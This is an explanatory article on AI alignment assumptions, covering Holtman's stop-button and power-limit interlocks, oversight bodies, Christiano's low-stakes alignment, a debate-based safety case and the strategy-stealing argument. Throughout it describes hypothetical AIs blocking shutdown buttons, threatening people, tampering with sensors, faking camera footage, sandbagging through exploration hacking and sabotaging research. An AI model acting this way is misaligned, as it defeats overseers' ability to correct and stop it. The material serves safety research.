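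He did not want to rely on proofs alone. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want researchers to show how it could fail if their key claims were wrong. He would also want them to train it under the worst conditions that their safety argument's assumptions allow, then test the result extensively. These tests might reveal an omission in the argument that nobody had noticed.

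### What carries over to alignment

The work on distributed agreement suggests asking, for any assumption in alignment, which guarantees would still hold if the assumption were false. Ideally, an AI would then become less useful but remain under human control, much as the computers stop making decisions but never contradict each other when their assumption fails.

This may be hard to arrange. The computers can safely wait because a delay does much less harm than conflicting records, but an AI that stopped work whenever its overseers fell behind might not be competitive.

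The system is also much harder to describe in AI alignment. SSH has a public standard that specifies every field in a packet, and the 2002 model still left out one that mattered. Cryptographers could add that field and prove a new theorem. An alignment argument about the whole world will always leave things out, and researchers may have no standard to check it against.

The evidence for the assumptions also differs. Engineers can measure how often a network delivers messages late, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for faster ways to factor large numbers. Nobody has a comparable record for institutions that oversee powerful AI. An unaligned AI might also act to make an assumption false. For example, if its developers rely on an oversight body to stop it, the AI has a reason to deceive or weaken that body.

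## Assuming a powerful oversight body

An oversight body is any combination of people, institutions and machines that can watch, correct and stop an AI. If developers can rely on one, many failure stories end early because somebody notices the AI gathering resources and switches it off.

The commenter who asked Christiano about safety interlocks, Koen Holtman, is a self-funded safety researcher who also works on AI standards. He thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to rule out worst-case stories by adding assumptions about the world, and he was glad to see Christiano encourage it, but he would not have chosen strategy-stealing as his first example. In his own designs, he assumes that people and machines are overseeing the AI and tries to make their job easier.

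### Why researchers avoid such assumptions

He traced part of the reluctance to a habit in machine learning. In the narrow sense, machine learning means approximating a function from examples of its inputs and outputs, and researchers by default assume nothing about what that function is. For an AI that acts in the world, the main function to approximate is the one that determines how its environment responds to each action. Any overseers are part of that environment, so a researcher who follows the habit cannot assume that anyone is there to press a stop button.

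This is probably only part of the explanation. Learning systems rely on some assumptions, as his own work shows. A table of everything the AI has observed so far would fit the data perfectly but be useless for predicting the result of a new action. Designers therefore usually bias the system toward compact functions, which amounts to assuming that the environment is fairly regular. They can build that bias into the software, whereas somebody has to set up and pay for an oversight body. Christiano also had his own reason for caution, since his worst case includes worlds with poor oversight.

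### Planning in a world without interlocks

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an AI that plans with a deliberately inaccurate model. The AI acts and gathers data in the learning world, and it plans in the planning world, a model inside its computer. It learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions and uses these predictions in the planning world. It repeatedly works out the best action there and then performs that action in the learning world.

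Designers normally want the planning world to be as accurate as possible. Holtman keeps the learned predictions but leaves out the safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under certain conditions. His AI has three:

- **A stop button.** Overseers can press it when the AI does something unexpected or unwanted.
- **A time limit.** The AI stops after a fixed number of steps, in case something has incapacitated the overseers.
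- **A power limit.** The AI stops if it becomes too good at achieving its goals, because it might then act too fast for anyone to press the button.

Formally, the AI is always in one of two modes, "go" or "stop". At step t, the next mode is

stop, if the mode is already stop, or someone has pressed the button, or t > T_max, or U > U_max

go, otherwise

In "go" mode the AI takes the action that is best in the planning world. In "stop" mode it does nothing, and it can never return to "go".

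The power limit depends on U, the total reward that the AI expects to collect in the planning world:

U = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

Here R₀ is the reward at the next step, R₁ the reward at the one after, and so on. E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the AI earns one point per paperclip, expects to make 10 a day, and γ is 0.99. Then U is 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000. If the designers set U_max at 2,000 and the AI discovers a way to make 50 paperclips a day, U rises to about 5,000 and the AI stops before it can carry out the plan. Holtman treats U as a measure of power because U is the same whether the AI would succeed through intelligence, money or anything else.

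Leaving the stop button out of the planning world removes the AI's most obvious reason to interfere with the button. Suppose an AI plans ten days ahead, makes 10 paperclips a day, and expects someone to press the button after five days. It could spend the first day blocking access to the button.

| | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner expects | 50 paperclips | 90 paperclips |
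| Holtman's planner expects | 100 paperclips | 90 paperclips |

The ordinary planner blocks the button. Holtman's AI plans as if it would carry on working after people pressed the button, even though the button would stop it in the real world. By that plan, blocking the button just wastes a day.

This works even if the AI knows about the button. One reader asked how designers could find and delete a learned model's concept of being turned off, since a curious AI might rediscover it. He replied that they don't have to find it, because the designers themselves write the rule that the planner can always keep acting, and training only fills in how the rest of the environment behaves.

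Researchers call the general difficulty the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) includes the requirement that an AI not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It notes that an earlier, broader version by Nate Soares and colleagues also asked for AIs that tend to repair safety measures that break. Holtman's AI has no direct reason to do that, because fixing a loose button would take time and produce no paperclips.

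### What the interlocks leave to the overseers

The AI could still have an indirect reason to block the stop button. In Holtman's example, it considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make paperclips. The people in the planning world behave like real people, so they may be more likely to give in if they cannot reach the button. The AI might therefore block the button before making its threat.

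If the AI expects overseers to win every race to the button, it has no reason to try this. If it expects to win, the plan may look so valuable that U exceeds U_max, and the power limit stops the AI before it takes the first step. If the plan doesn't push U above U_max, the AI has become unsafe. The interlocks therefore depend on the overseers being quick and on the AI knowing it.

The AI might also build a second AI to help it. The power limit measures what the two could achieve together, so it may stop the first AI before it finishes the second. But the interlock does not stop a second AI that is already running, and the first AI had no reason to build interlocks into it. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

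### The assumption about mispredictions

This assumes that the learned model is reasonably accurate. If the model wrongly predicted that pressing the stop button would set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory, the AI would have a direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it, even in the planning world.

In a comment to Christiano, Holtman assumes that one such error is very unlikely, namely predicting that a plan that removes the interlocks would leave the computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan.

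His earlier paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), gives a detailed example of a similar error. An AI runs a car factory from a computer in a separate building. Sensors watch the five meters of mostly empty space around the computer. If anything enters that space, the sensors alert human responders and the AI receives a penalty.

The AI considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots and driving it into the building to tamper with the computer, so that the computer registers more cars than the factory makes. The model has no example of a dotted robot setting off the sensors, and it estimates only a 0.027% chance of a penalty at each step, so the AI goes ahead. The robot enters at step 8 and the sensors detect it, but the model does not correct its estimate in time. By step 15 the tampering has corrupted the AI's software, and at step 20 the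 factory explodes and kills several people.

Such a small number matters for a penalty that Holtman proposes in the 2021 paper. He caps the AI's reward so that tampering can never gain it more than an amount B, and sets the penalty for a detected break-in at 200B. If the AI thinks it has a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2B, which is more than it could gain. But at 0.027%, the expected penalty is only about 0.05B per step. The penalty reliably deters the AI only if the AI thinks the chance of detection is above 0.5%.

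The designers could raise the penalty, but an AI that faced an enormous penalty for any break-in might neglect its work and build defenses around the computer instead. These defenses could harm bystanders.

### Residual risk and how to test it

Holtman lists three ways the AI could still damage its interlocks. It might have an unrelated reason to do so, such as to use the parts as scrap metal. Its model might mispredict the effects of an action. Or it might damage them by accident while trying random actions to learn. Designers can make all of these less likely, but he argues that no technique can provably reduce the risk to zero, because someone can always construct an unlikely story in which the AI ends up unsafe.

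He therefore describes the task as reducing the chance of failure to a residual risk, the chance that remains after the safeguards and assumptions are in place. Society then has to decide whether the AI's benefits justify that risk.

The polka-dot error would be relatively easy to study with the simulations Holtman suggested. Researchers could build a virtual factory and see how often a model fails to predict that an intruding robot will set off the sensors. They could use the results to decide how much empty space the computer needs around it. The physics is simple enough that they might also calculate some answers directly.

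*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* contrasts this with an AI that speeds up a production line without predicting that the changes will cause an explosion 20 minutes later. The explosion is harder to simulate because small changes can amplify each other, as when wind and traffic make a bridge sway. The hardest cases involve people and the AI learning from each other.

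Bridge designers also face some uncertainty that they cannot remove by calculation. They might require steel three times as strong as they calculate is necessary. That number comes partly from measurement and partly from what the paper calls a safety culture, the shared written and unwritten rules for making decisions when the science is unclear. These rules also reflect values. For example, people accept more deaths per kilometer from cars than from airplanes.

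But testing a planner's model has a difficulty that testing steel does not: the planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to find errors that make bad plans look good. If an AI can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans. Even if the model made a dangerous error on only one plan in a quadrillion, it would be wrong about 100,000 plans.

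This calculation is too pessimistic if the errors have a common cause. A model that has learned that any solid object sets off the sensors will be right about robots of every color. Still, researchers would learn little by testing the model on randomly chosen plans, so they should have a planner search for plans on which the model fails.

### Is "very unlikely" good enough?

The discussion contains no reply from Christiano to Holtman's question about whether this assumption fits his method.

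Christiano's description of the method suggests that he would not ignore the polka-dot story, however unlikely it is. The story includes what the model gets wrong, why the error leads to a dangerous plan, and how people die. It does not obviously contradict anything we know about the world.

A researcher could still prove that the AI is safe if the assumption, A, holds. To decide whether to use the AI, though, we would have to ask how likely A is to be false:

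probability of disaster ≤ probability that A is false + probability of disaster when A is true

The proof can reduce the last term to zero within its model. Researchers would have to estimate the other term by experiment, because it depends on what neural networks learn. The assumption is therefore a legitimate condition, but a method that needs it has not passed the worst-case test.

The two researchers may disagree less in practice than this suggests, because Christiano draws no firm line between plausible and implausible stories. Enough good evidence about mispredictions could make some kinds of error too implausible to count.

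Holtman also wants several layers of protection, so that protection is lost only if all of them fail at once. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But his interlocks run on the same computer, so damage to it could disable all three. A cutoff switch in another building, under the overseers' control, would add more protection than another rule in the AI's software.

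### What an oversight body has to do

The assumption that a powerful body is overseeing an AI combines at least five premises:

- **The body exists.** Somebody has the job of watching this AI and the authority to stop it.
- **It sees what matters.** Its cameras, records and tests show what the AI is really doing.
- **It understands what it sees.** It can tell a dangerous action from a harmless one.
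- **It can act in time.** It can stop the AI, and anything the AI has built, before the harm becomes irreversible.
- **It is not captured.** Neither the AI nor its developer controls the body's decisions through threats, persuasion or money.

If any of these five premises is false, the body may not prevent a disaster. Assuming all of them can be unsafe even when each is fairly safe on its own. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

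The premises are probably not independent. An AI that can hide its actions gains time, and a developer with influence over its inspectors can limit what they see. The AI could also pressure people without trying to escape control. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* notes that designers might penalize an AI for uncertain results, which would give it a reason to push the people around it to behave more predictably.

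Christiano's story about the faked camera images challenges the premise that the overseers see what matters. Even an oversight body with unlimited legal power would have no reason to use it while the images looked fine. More inspectors would not help if they all watched the same video.

Inspecting the AI's other actions instead of relying on the video might not be enough. In Christiano's detailed version of the story, the overseers could have full records of the altered configuration files and the email without recognizing the security hole. To exclude the story, a researcher would have to assume that overseers can understand any plan the AI might use to tamper with the cameras. This is close to assuming that they can already find out what the AI knows, which is the problem in the diamond example.

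### Making the AI easier to oversee

Holtman replies that overseers do not need to be as capable if the AI is weaker. He told Christiano that his own interlocks help oversight by making the AI less smart in very specific ways, whereas he thought Christiano was mainly trying to make the overseers smarter.

One of his designs, for example, plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never develops abilities that would become useful only after that, so overseers have fewer hidden purposes to worry about. Mistakes in its goals about the distant future also do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the AI, they could exploit its failure to think further ahead.

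The power limit could stop some versions of the camera story. If the AI finds a way to fake a video that looks far better than any real future, its expected reward jumps and the interlock stops it. But if the fake looks only slightly better than honest work, the AI's expected reward might stay below the limit, and the overseers would again have to notice the tampering themselves.

Holtman also proposes a trap for an AI that has learned to fool the sensors around its computer. The designers put a button inside another protected area and offer the AI a large reward for pressing it. The reward is smaller than the penalty for a detected break-in, so the AI tries to press the button only if it thinks it can avoid detection. Breaking into the computer building would bring a bigger penalty and a smaller gain, so an AI with limited resources tries the button first. Pressing it triggers an interlock,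 and the overseers learn that their sensors have a weakness before they know what the weakness is.

If the designers can read and edit the planning world, they could also make the overseers look stronger than they are. For instance, they might give the people in it powerful weapons or allies, so the AI expects to lose any fight. Holtman warns that in some designs this may make the real AI more dangerous.

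These measures reduce what the overseers have to do, but they also make the AI less useful. An AI that cannot plan far ahead will miss profitable investments, and one that stops when it becomes too effective will lose to a rival without that limit. Developers would have to set the limit high enough for useful work and low enough for safety, and there may be no such level. If the restricted AI is not competitive, the researcher must also assume that nobody will build the unrestricted version. A regulator might ensure this, but it would have to oversee every developer, not just one AI.

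### Oversight bodies in late 2026

Of the real institutions that could be compared with this assumption in late 2026, the European Commission had the clearest legal authority. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models, fining companies, and requiring them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers come close to meeting the first premise, at least for models on the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, when an AI might already be able to tamper with its developer's systems. A regulator that works through formal requests is also unlikely to act fast enough to shut down an AI before the AI can prevent it.

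Evaluators inside a laboratory could see more, and sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. These evaluators would still need the skill to understand what they saw and the authority to stop it. They would also depend on the company for access, so their independence would be less certain.

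Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who found a serious problem could not use it to force a company to stop.

Together, these arrangements make it more reasonable to assume that somebody is watching the leading developers, but they give much less reason to assume that the watchers would understand a deceptive plan and stop it in time.

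## Assuming that no single decision matters much

An oversight body can help only if it acts before the harm becomes irreversible. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano studies a setting where people always have time to intervene. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, so that only its average behavior over a long period matters. The period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI.

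This is a strong requirement. It means that no AI in the world can seize resources quickly or corrupt its own training, and that if one tries, its developers can change its behavior before anything irreversible happens.

### Which failure stories survive

Suppose a company lets an AI approve its payments. One failure story goes like this:

1. The AI approves payments correctly throughout training.
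2. Months later, it receives an invoice in a format it has never seen.
3. It misreads the invoice and sends the company's entire savings to a stranger.
4. The company goes bankrupt before anyone can retrain the AI.

The low-stakes assumption excludes this story, because no single payment could be that large. The AI might still misread the invoice, but the company would lose only a little money and would then add the invoice to the training data.

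Now suppose the training signal rewards the wrong thing everywhere:

1. People rate each payment after reading the AI's explanation of it.
2. The AI learns that a reassuring explanation earns a high rating, whether or not the payment was sensible.
3. It approves many small, bad payments and explains them all well.
4. The developers retrain it on the new ratings, which reward the same behavior.

The assumption doesn't rule out this story, because no single payment does much harm. Retraining doesn't help, since the raters keep making the same mistake. The story about faked camera images also remains possible if the AI gains its influence gradually.

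Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes many tiny steps spread over thousands of days. He thinks AI could still cause huge trouble there if people could not understand the steps.

### Why a good training signal is most of what remains

Alignment researchers often divide their problem in two. Outer alignment means finding an objective that rewards the right behavior. Inner alignment means making sure that the AI pursues this objective even when its inputs differ from those it was trained on, a change called distributional shift.

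If the stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate unusual inputs. They can wait until such inputs turn up, let the AI handle some of them badly, and train on the results. As long as they keep doing this, the AI adapts with little harm done, and the developers' main task is to find a good training signal.

Christiano could have assumed directly that a model generalizes correctly once its objective is good. He worried that this would hide a central difficulty, which is how a model generalizes from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't.

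He also likes that low stakes is an assumption about the environment. In a discussion of the post with Shah, he argued that this makes the assumption hard to exploit unfairly, because it doesn't help a training algorithm that itself raises the stakes. He admitted that the environment and the training algorithm aren't fully separate, since his formal definition of the stakes depends partly on the training procedure.

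Another reader noticed that the assumption moves some of the difficulty from the model to the training signal. The AI no longer has to get the strange invoice right the first time, but someone still has to be able to recognize the mistake.

### Bounding the loss

If each error costs at most c, and the AI makes at most m errors before training corrects it, then

total loss ≤ mc

If the AI makes 1,000 errors and each loses at most one millionth of everything at stake, the total loss is at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

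The bound is useful only if both c and m are small. In the story about reassuring explanations, training never corrects the errors, and the company could have lost everything after a million errors.

If one of the 1,000 errors is irreversible and destroys everything at stake, the total loss is 100%, even though the other 999 together still account for less than 0.1%. To cover that error, c would have to be 1. The bound would then be 1,000 times everything at stake, so the developers would learn nothing from it.

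An action with a tiny chance of disaster can still count as low-stakes if c measures expected loss. If 1,000 errors each carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total chance is about 0.1%. But c has to cover the worst action available to the AI, and an AI that wanted a disaster would choose the action most likely to cause one.

Christiano's own version limits how fast the errors add up. He compares the AI with an aligned one over T decisions. He writes ρ for the most that any one decision can cost and k for the delay, in decisions, before new data can affect the AI's behavior. The goal is to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of

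ρk√T

He first divides the loss among the individual decisions. Suppose an AI makes three decisions, and aligned decisions throughout would produce 100 units of value. If the AI makes the first decision and an aligned AI makes the rest, the result is 99. The result is still 99 if the AI makes the first two, and 97 if it makes all three. The losses from the three decisions are 1, 0 and 2, which add up to the total loss of 3.

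If the training signal is perfect and the learning problem is convex, online learning theory limits how fast this sum can grow. Convex roughly means that the problem has a single valley, so the learner can always reach the bottom by going downhill. Ignoring the constant, if ρ is one millionth of the total value, k is 1 and T is a million, the limit is again 0.1%. Four times as many decisions would only double the limit, because the AI makes fewer mistakes as it learns.

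Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano has no proof that the limit applies. He plausibly expects something similar to hold, because a training method that is bad at finding good networks would hold back aligned and unaligned AIs alike. Any satisfactory alignment scheme must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

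Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most guarantees of this kind assume every mistake is recoverable, because the algorithms essentially learn by trying everything. When some mistakes are irreparable, the chances of avoiding them multiply across decisions, so an AI that is 99.9% likely to avoid catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them.

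Plaut and his coauthors prove that, in general, an algorithm that could make such mistakes must either keep asking a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, the algorithm can ask less and less often. But the developers then need a mentor who knows which actions are safe.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute base a detailed argument on the low-stakes assumption. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent inside an AI company will not cause unacceptable outcomes, even if it could. They focus on the danger that the agent will sabotage research, for example by faking data.

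The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data center. A second copy of the AI answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. This copy needs its own similar argument.

The developers train the agent through debate. One debater defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The debaters keep breaking down one of the claims until it is simple enough for a model of a human judge to assess. The rules should make honesty, meaning giving correct answers, the best strategy.

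The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to the best strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To keep the error rate down, the developers use debates to assess every action the agent takes in deployment, and they retrain it at regular intervals. An agent that had only pretended to be honest would therefore face the same training pressure in deployment as before. But the retraining would come too late if a few dishonest actions could do serious damage before the next round.

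The claim that the remaining errors are tolerable also depends on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a hostile and highly competent agent could cause. They then consider how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, a number they call Z.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them, about 10, are bad. The agent probably cannot carry out sabotage that takes 50 bad actions, but the argument fails if sabotage takes only 5. To make sabotage harder, the developers hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them.

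The bad actions must also be spread across runs. Over 100 runs, an agent with the same average error rate takes about 1,000 bad actions, and it could do a lot of damage by saving them all for one paper. Resetting the data center between runs makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

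They also extend Christiano's bound to cover an imperfect training signal. The loss is now at most a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ε′ is the fraction of cases that well-trained debaters still get wrong. With the same numbers as before, the first term is 0.1%. If ε′ is 1%, the second term is 1%, and it doubles whenever the number of decisions doubles. More retraining of the same kind does not remove these errors, because the debates themselves reward them.

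### What the sketch lacks

Buhl and colleagues think current techniques are not enough to turn the sketch into a strong safety argument. The biggest gap is exploration hacking, which nobody yet knows how to rule out reliably. A model that does this avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. The developers would see its performance level off and might wrongly conclude that it had learned the best strategy.

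A debater might also win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The sketch's protocol, prover-estimator debate, should prevent this for questions whose answers are stable, so that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the conclusion. For other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

The human judgments could be wrong as well. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent could learn to exploit a bias that the judges share. It might also mislead people with statements that are each true.

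The low-stakes assumption could stop being true after the developers have checked it. Continued training may make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to sabotage a paper. The developers would have to keep re-estimating Z, even though they need the estimate because they cannot judge all of the agent's work directly.

### Follow-up work in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves the debate protocol. In its example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers do not. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her.

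If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would change the result, and Bob might have to check every paper. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

With this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, which leaves room for a dishonest answer on a rare but important question. The stronger guarantee could therefore matter for high-stakes uses, but it still covers only stable questions. Developers would also have to show separately that training finds the honest strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on this kind of oversight should center on learning.

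Three of the sketch's four authors have since raised a problem with using AI agents for alignment research, one of the uses they had hoped to treat as low-stakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that study whether the next AI will be safe. Each paper the agents write may matter little, but the developers combine the papers into an overall assessment and use it to decide whether to deploy the next AI, a decision that could be irreversible.

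Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training on human feedback favors research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, people might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned AI.

The errors may also be correlated. If ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, they could all be wrong, much as Holtman's interlocks could all fail together because they run on the same computer. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not handle correlated errors satisfactorily.

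Some early evidence is more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on failures that researchers can measure with benchmarks or automated audits, but cautions that this may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Neither result removes Bowkis and colleagues' concern about honest mistakes in work that people cannot easily check.

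### Leaving high-stakes failures for later

The main objection to the low-stakes assumption is that the most valuable uses of AI are high-stakes. A company might save far more by letting an AI negotiate its mergers than by letting it approve small invoices. Buhl and colleagues concede that the assumption probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

Christiano replies that alignment divides roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and that researchers can start with the first. The low-stakes problem is no harder than the whole problem, so anyone who gets stuck on it would have got stuck anyway. He also expects the work to help with catastrophes, because a good training signal probably requires finding out what the model knows, which would help people catch a model planning something treacherous.

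*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for preventing the catastrophes, in which developers look for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them in advance. The payment company, for example, would invent strange invoices before giving the AI access to the company's savings. Someone has to recognize the failures, so a better training signal could directly improve the method. They must also find the dangerous inputs before the AI meets them in use, which is the difficulty that the low-stakes assumption removes.

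Buhl and colleagues suggest having the AI generate many candidate actions and evaluating them before it carries any out. They think this could partly replace training after the fact, but they do not expect it to make high-stakes uses safe by itself.

Christiano's reply is a good reason to work on the low-stakes problem first, but it doesn't make a low-stakes solution safe to use where the stakes are high. Until researchers can handle catastrophes too, the company would have to limit the size of each payment and accept that a less cautious competitor may get more out of the same AI.

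## The strategy-stealing assumption and the argument for it

Even a company that tightly limits its own AI has to compete with people who use unaligned AI without such limits. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence.

The name comes from a proof about board games, and the main argument for the assumption comes from a theorem about coalitions.

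### Stealing a strategy in Hex

Two players play Hex on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. They take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and the stones never move. One player tries to join the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to join the left and right edges. When the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so a draw is impossible.

Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, credit the mathematician John Nash with the observation that the first player can always win if the board has sides of equal length. The proof starts by supposing the opposite:

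1. Suppose the second player has a winning strategy, meaning a rule that leads to a win whatever the first player does.
2. The first player puts a stone anywhere. She then ignores it and pretends to be the second player, following the same rule with the two pairs of edges swapped.
3. If the rule tells her to use the cell she has already filled, she puts a stone on any other empty cell and ignores that one instead.
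4. She always has the stones that the rule calls for, plus one extra. An extra stone can't break a chain, so she wins.
5. Both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy after all.

In a finite two-player game with no chance, hidden information or draws, one player must have a winning strategy. Since the second player doesn't have one, the first player must.

The proof needs the game to be symmetric, so that each player can use the other's strategy. As *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) puts it, every legal move for one player must correspond to a legal move for the other. For example, a board one cell high and two cells wide isn't symmetric. The player joining top to bottom needs only one cell, while the player joining left to right needs both. The top-to-bottom player wins even when moving second, because the opponent can't take both cells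 in one move.

The proof also requires that an extra move never hurts. This is true in Hex but not in chess, where a player sometimes loses only because the rules don't allow passing. If a game can end in a draw, as tic-tac-toe can, the proof shows only that the second player can't force a win.

### Knowing that a winning strategy exists

The proof does not help the first player choose a move. On a two-by-two board she can win without help by taking a cell that touches both cells in the opposite row, because her opponent can block only one of them. But nobody knows a concrete winning strategy except on very small boards, according to Demer and Selinger (2025) in *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*.

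Bodwin and Grossman describe an extreme case in which any two-player game that can't end in a draw is given a new opening move, where the first player chooses which side to play. She can certainly win the new game, because one of the sides has a winning strategy. But she would have to solve the original game to know which side to choose.

The same thing happens in Chomp, a game played with a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top right square is poisoned. Players take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with everything that remains below it and to its left. Whoever eats the poison loses. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left corner. If her opponent has no winning reply, she wins. If he has one, that reply would have removed the corner too, so she could have opened with it herself. Either way she has a winning first move, but the argument doesn't show which move it is.

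Bodwin and Grossman then studied how hard it is to find such a move in a broad class of games like Hex, in which players take turns claiming items and the first to complete one of their winning sets wins. They proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, even when draws are impossible. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists don't expect to find efficient methods for problems this hard.

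Their proof builds a new game from a half-finished Hex position in which Red moves next, because earlier work had shown that it is PSPACE-hard to determine who wins from such positions. The new game contains two copies of the position and two special items, r and b. A player who gets both items wins at once, so when one player takes either item, the other has to take the remaining one. The player with r then needs a Red win on at least one board, and the player with b needs a Blue win on both.

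Move b is the only winning first move if Blue can win the original position, and it loses if Red can. So anyone who could find a winning first move would also know who wins the original position. The result applies to the class as a whole, but some games in it are easy, such as those where every first move is equivalent.

People competing with an AI could know that a good strategy exists and still lose because they don't have it, just as a novice who has read Nash's proof will lose to an expert.

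### Taylor's theorems about coalitions

Christiano's argument relies on *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor. The games it covers can have any number of players, who all act at once and divide a fixed prize.

Each of n players chooses an action from the same list. Player i's action is aᵢ, and x is a fact about the world that the players may not know, such as which of two minerals will become valuable. Player i receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ). The game is unit-sum if no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1.

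The game is symmetric if the shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are. If Alice and Bob swap actions, they also swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same. Formally, for every way p of reordering the players,

s_p(i)(x, a₁, …, aₙ) = sᵢ(x, a_p(1), …, a_p(n))

It is easy to get this formula wrong. Taylor's post has p(i) on the same side as the reordered actions:

sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) = s_p(i)(x, a_p(1), …, a_p(n))

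Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same mistake in a 1986 economics paper. If player 1 chooses red and players 2 and 3 choose blue, the mistaken formula requires player 1 to get the same share as player 2 would get if player 3 were the one choosing red. This equates the share of a player who chooses red with that of a player who chooses blue. Ham proves that with three or more players, the mistaken formula forces everyone's payoffs to be equal, so in a unit-sum game every player would get 1/n whatever anyone did. Taylor's proofs rely on the ordinary meaning of symmetry, so the mistake does not affect them.

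A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. The rule they use is their policy. Taylor proves two theorems about coalitions.

**Theorem 1.** For any number of players and any small positive number ε, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can expect a share of at least 1 − ε.

To prove this, Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number from 1 to k, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize equally. A majority coalition picks one number at random and has all its members choose it, which makes it the most popular. Each outsider has a 1 in k chance of picking the same number. If k is 1,000, the outsiders together can expect at most 0.1% of the prize.

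In some symmetric games a majority can take nearly everything, so no strategy can guarantee a minority a substantial share in every symmetric game.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the policies of all the other players, the coalition has a policy that wins an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x is.

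The proof works by copying:

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single group of m players. They make up at most 1/k of all the players, so the coalition has at least (k − 1)m members.
2. Divide the coalition into k − 1 teams of m players each. Any players left over can do whatever they like.
3. Each team chooses its actions using the outsiders' policy, making its own random choices.
4. There are now k groups of the same size using the same policy. Swapping any two of them would leave the game unchanged, so they all have the same expected share.
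5. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so each group expects at most 1/k.
6. The outsiders are one of these groups. The coalition gets everything they don't, which is at least 1 − 1/k, or (k − 1)/k.

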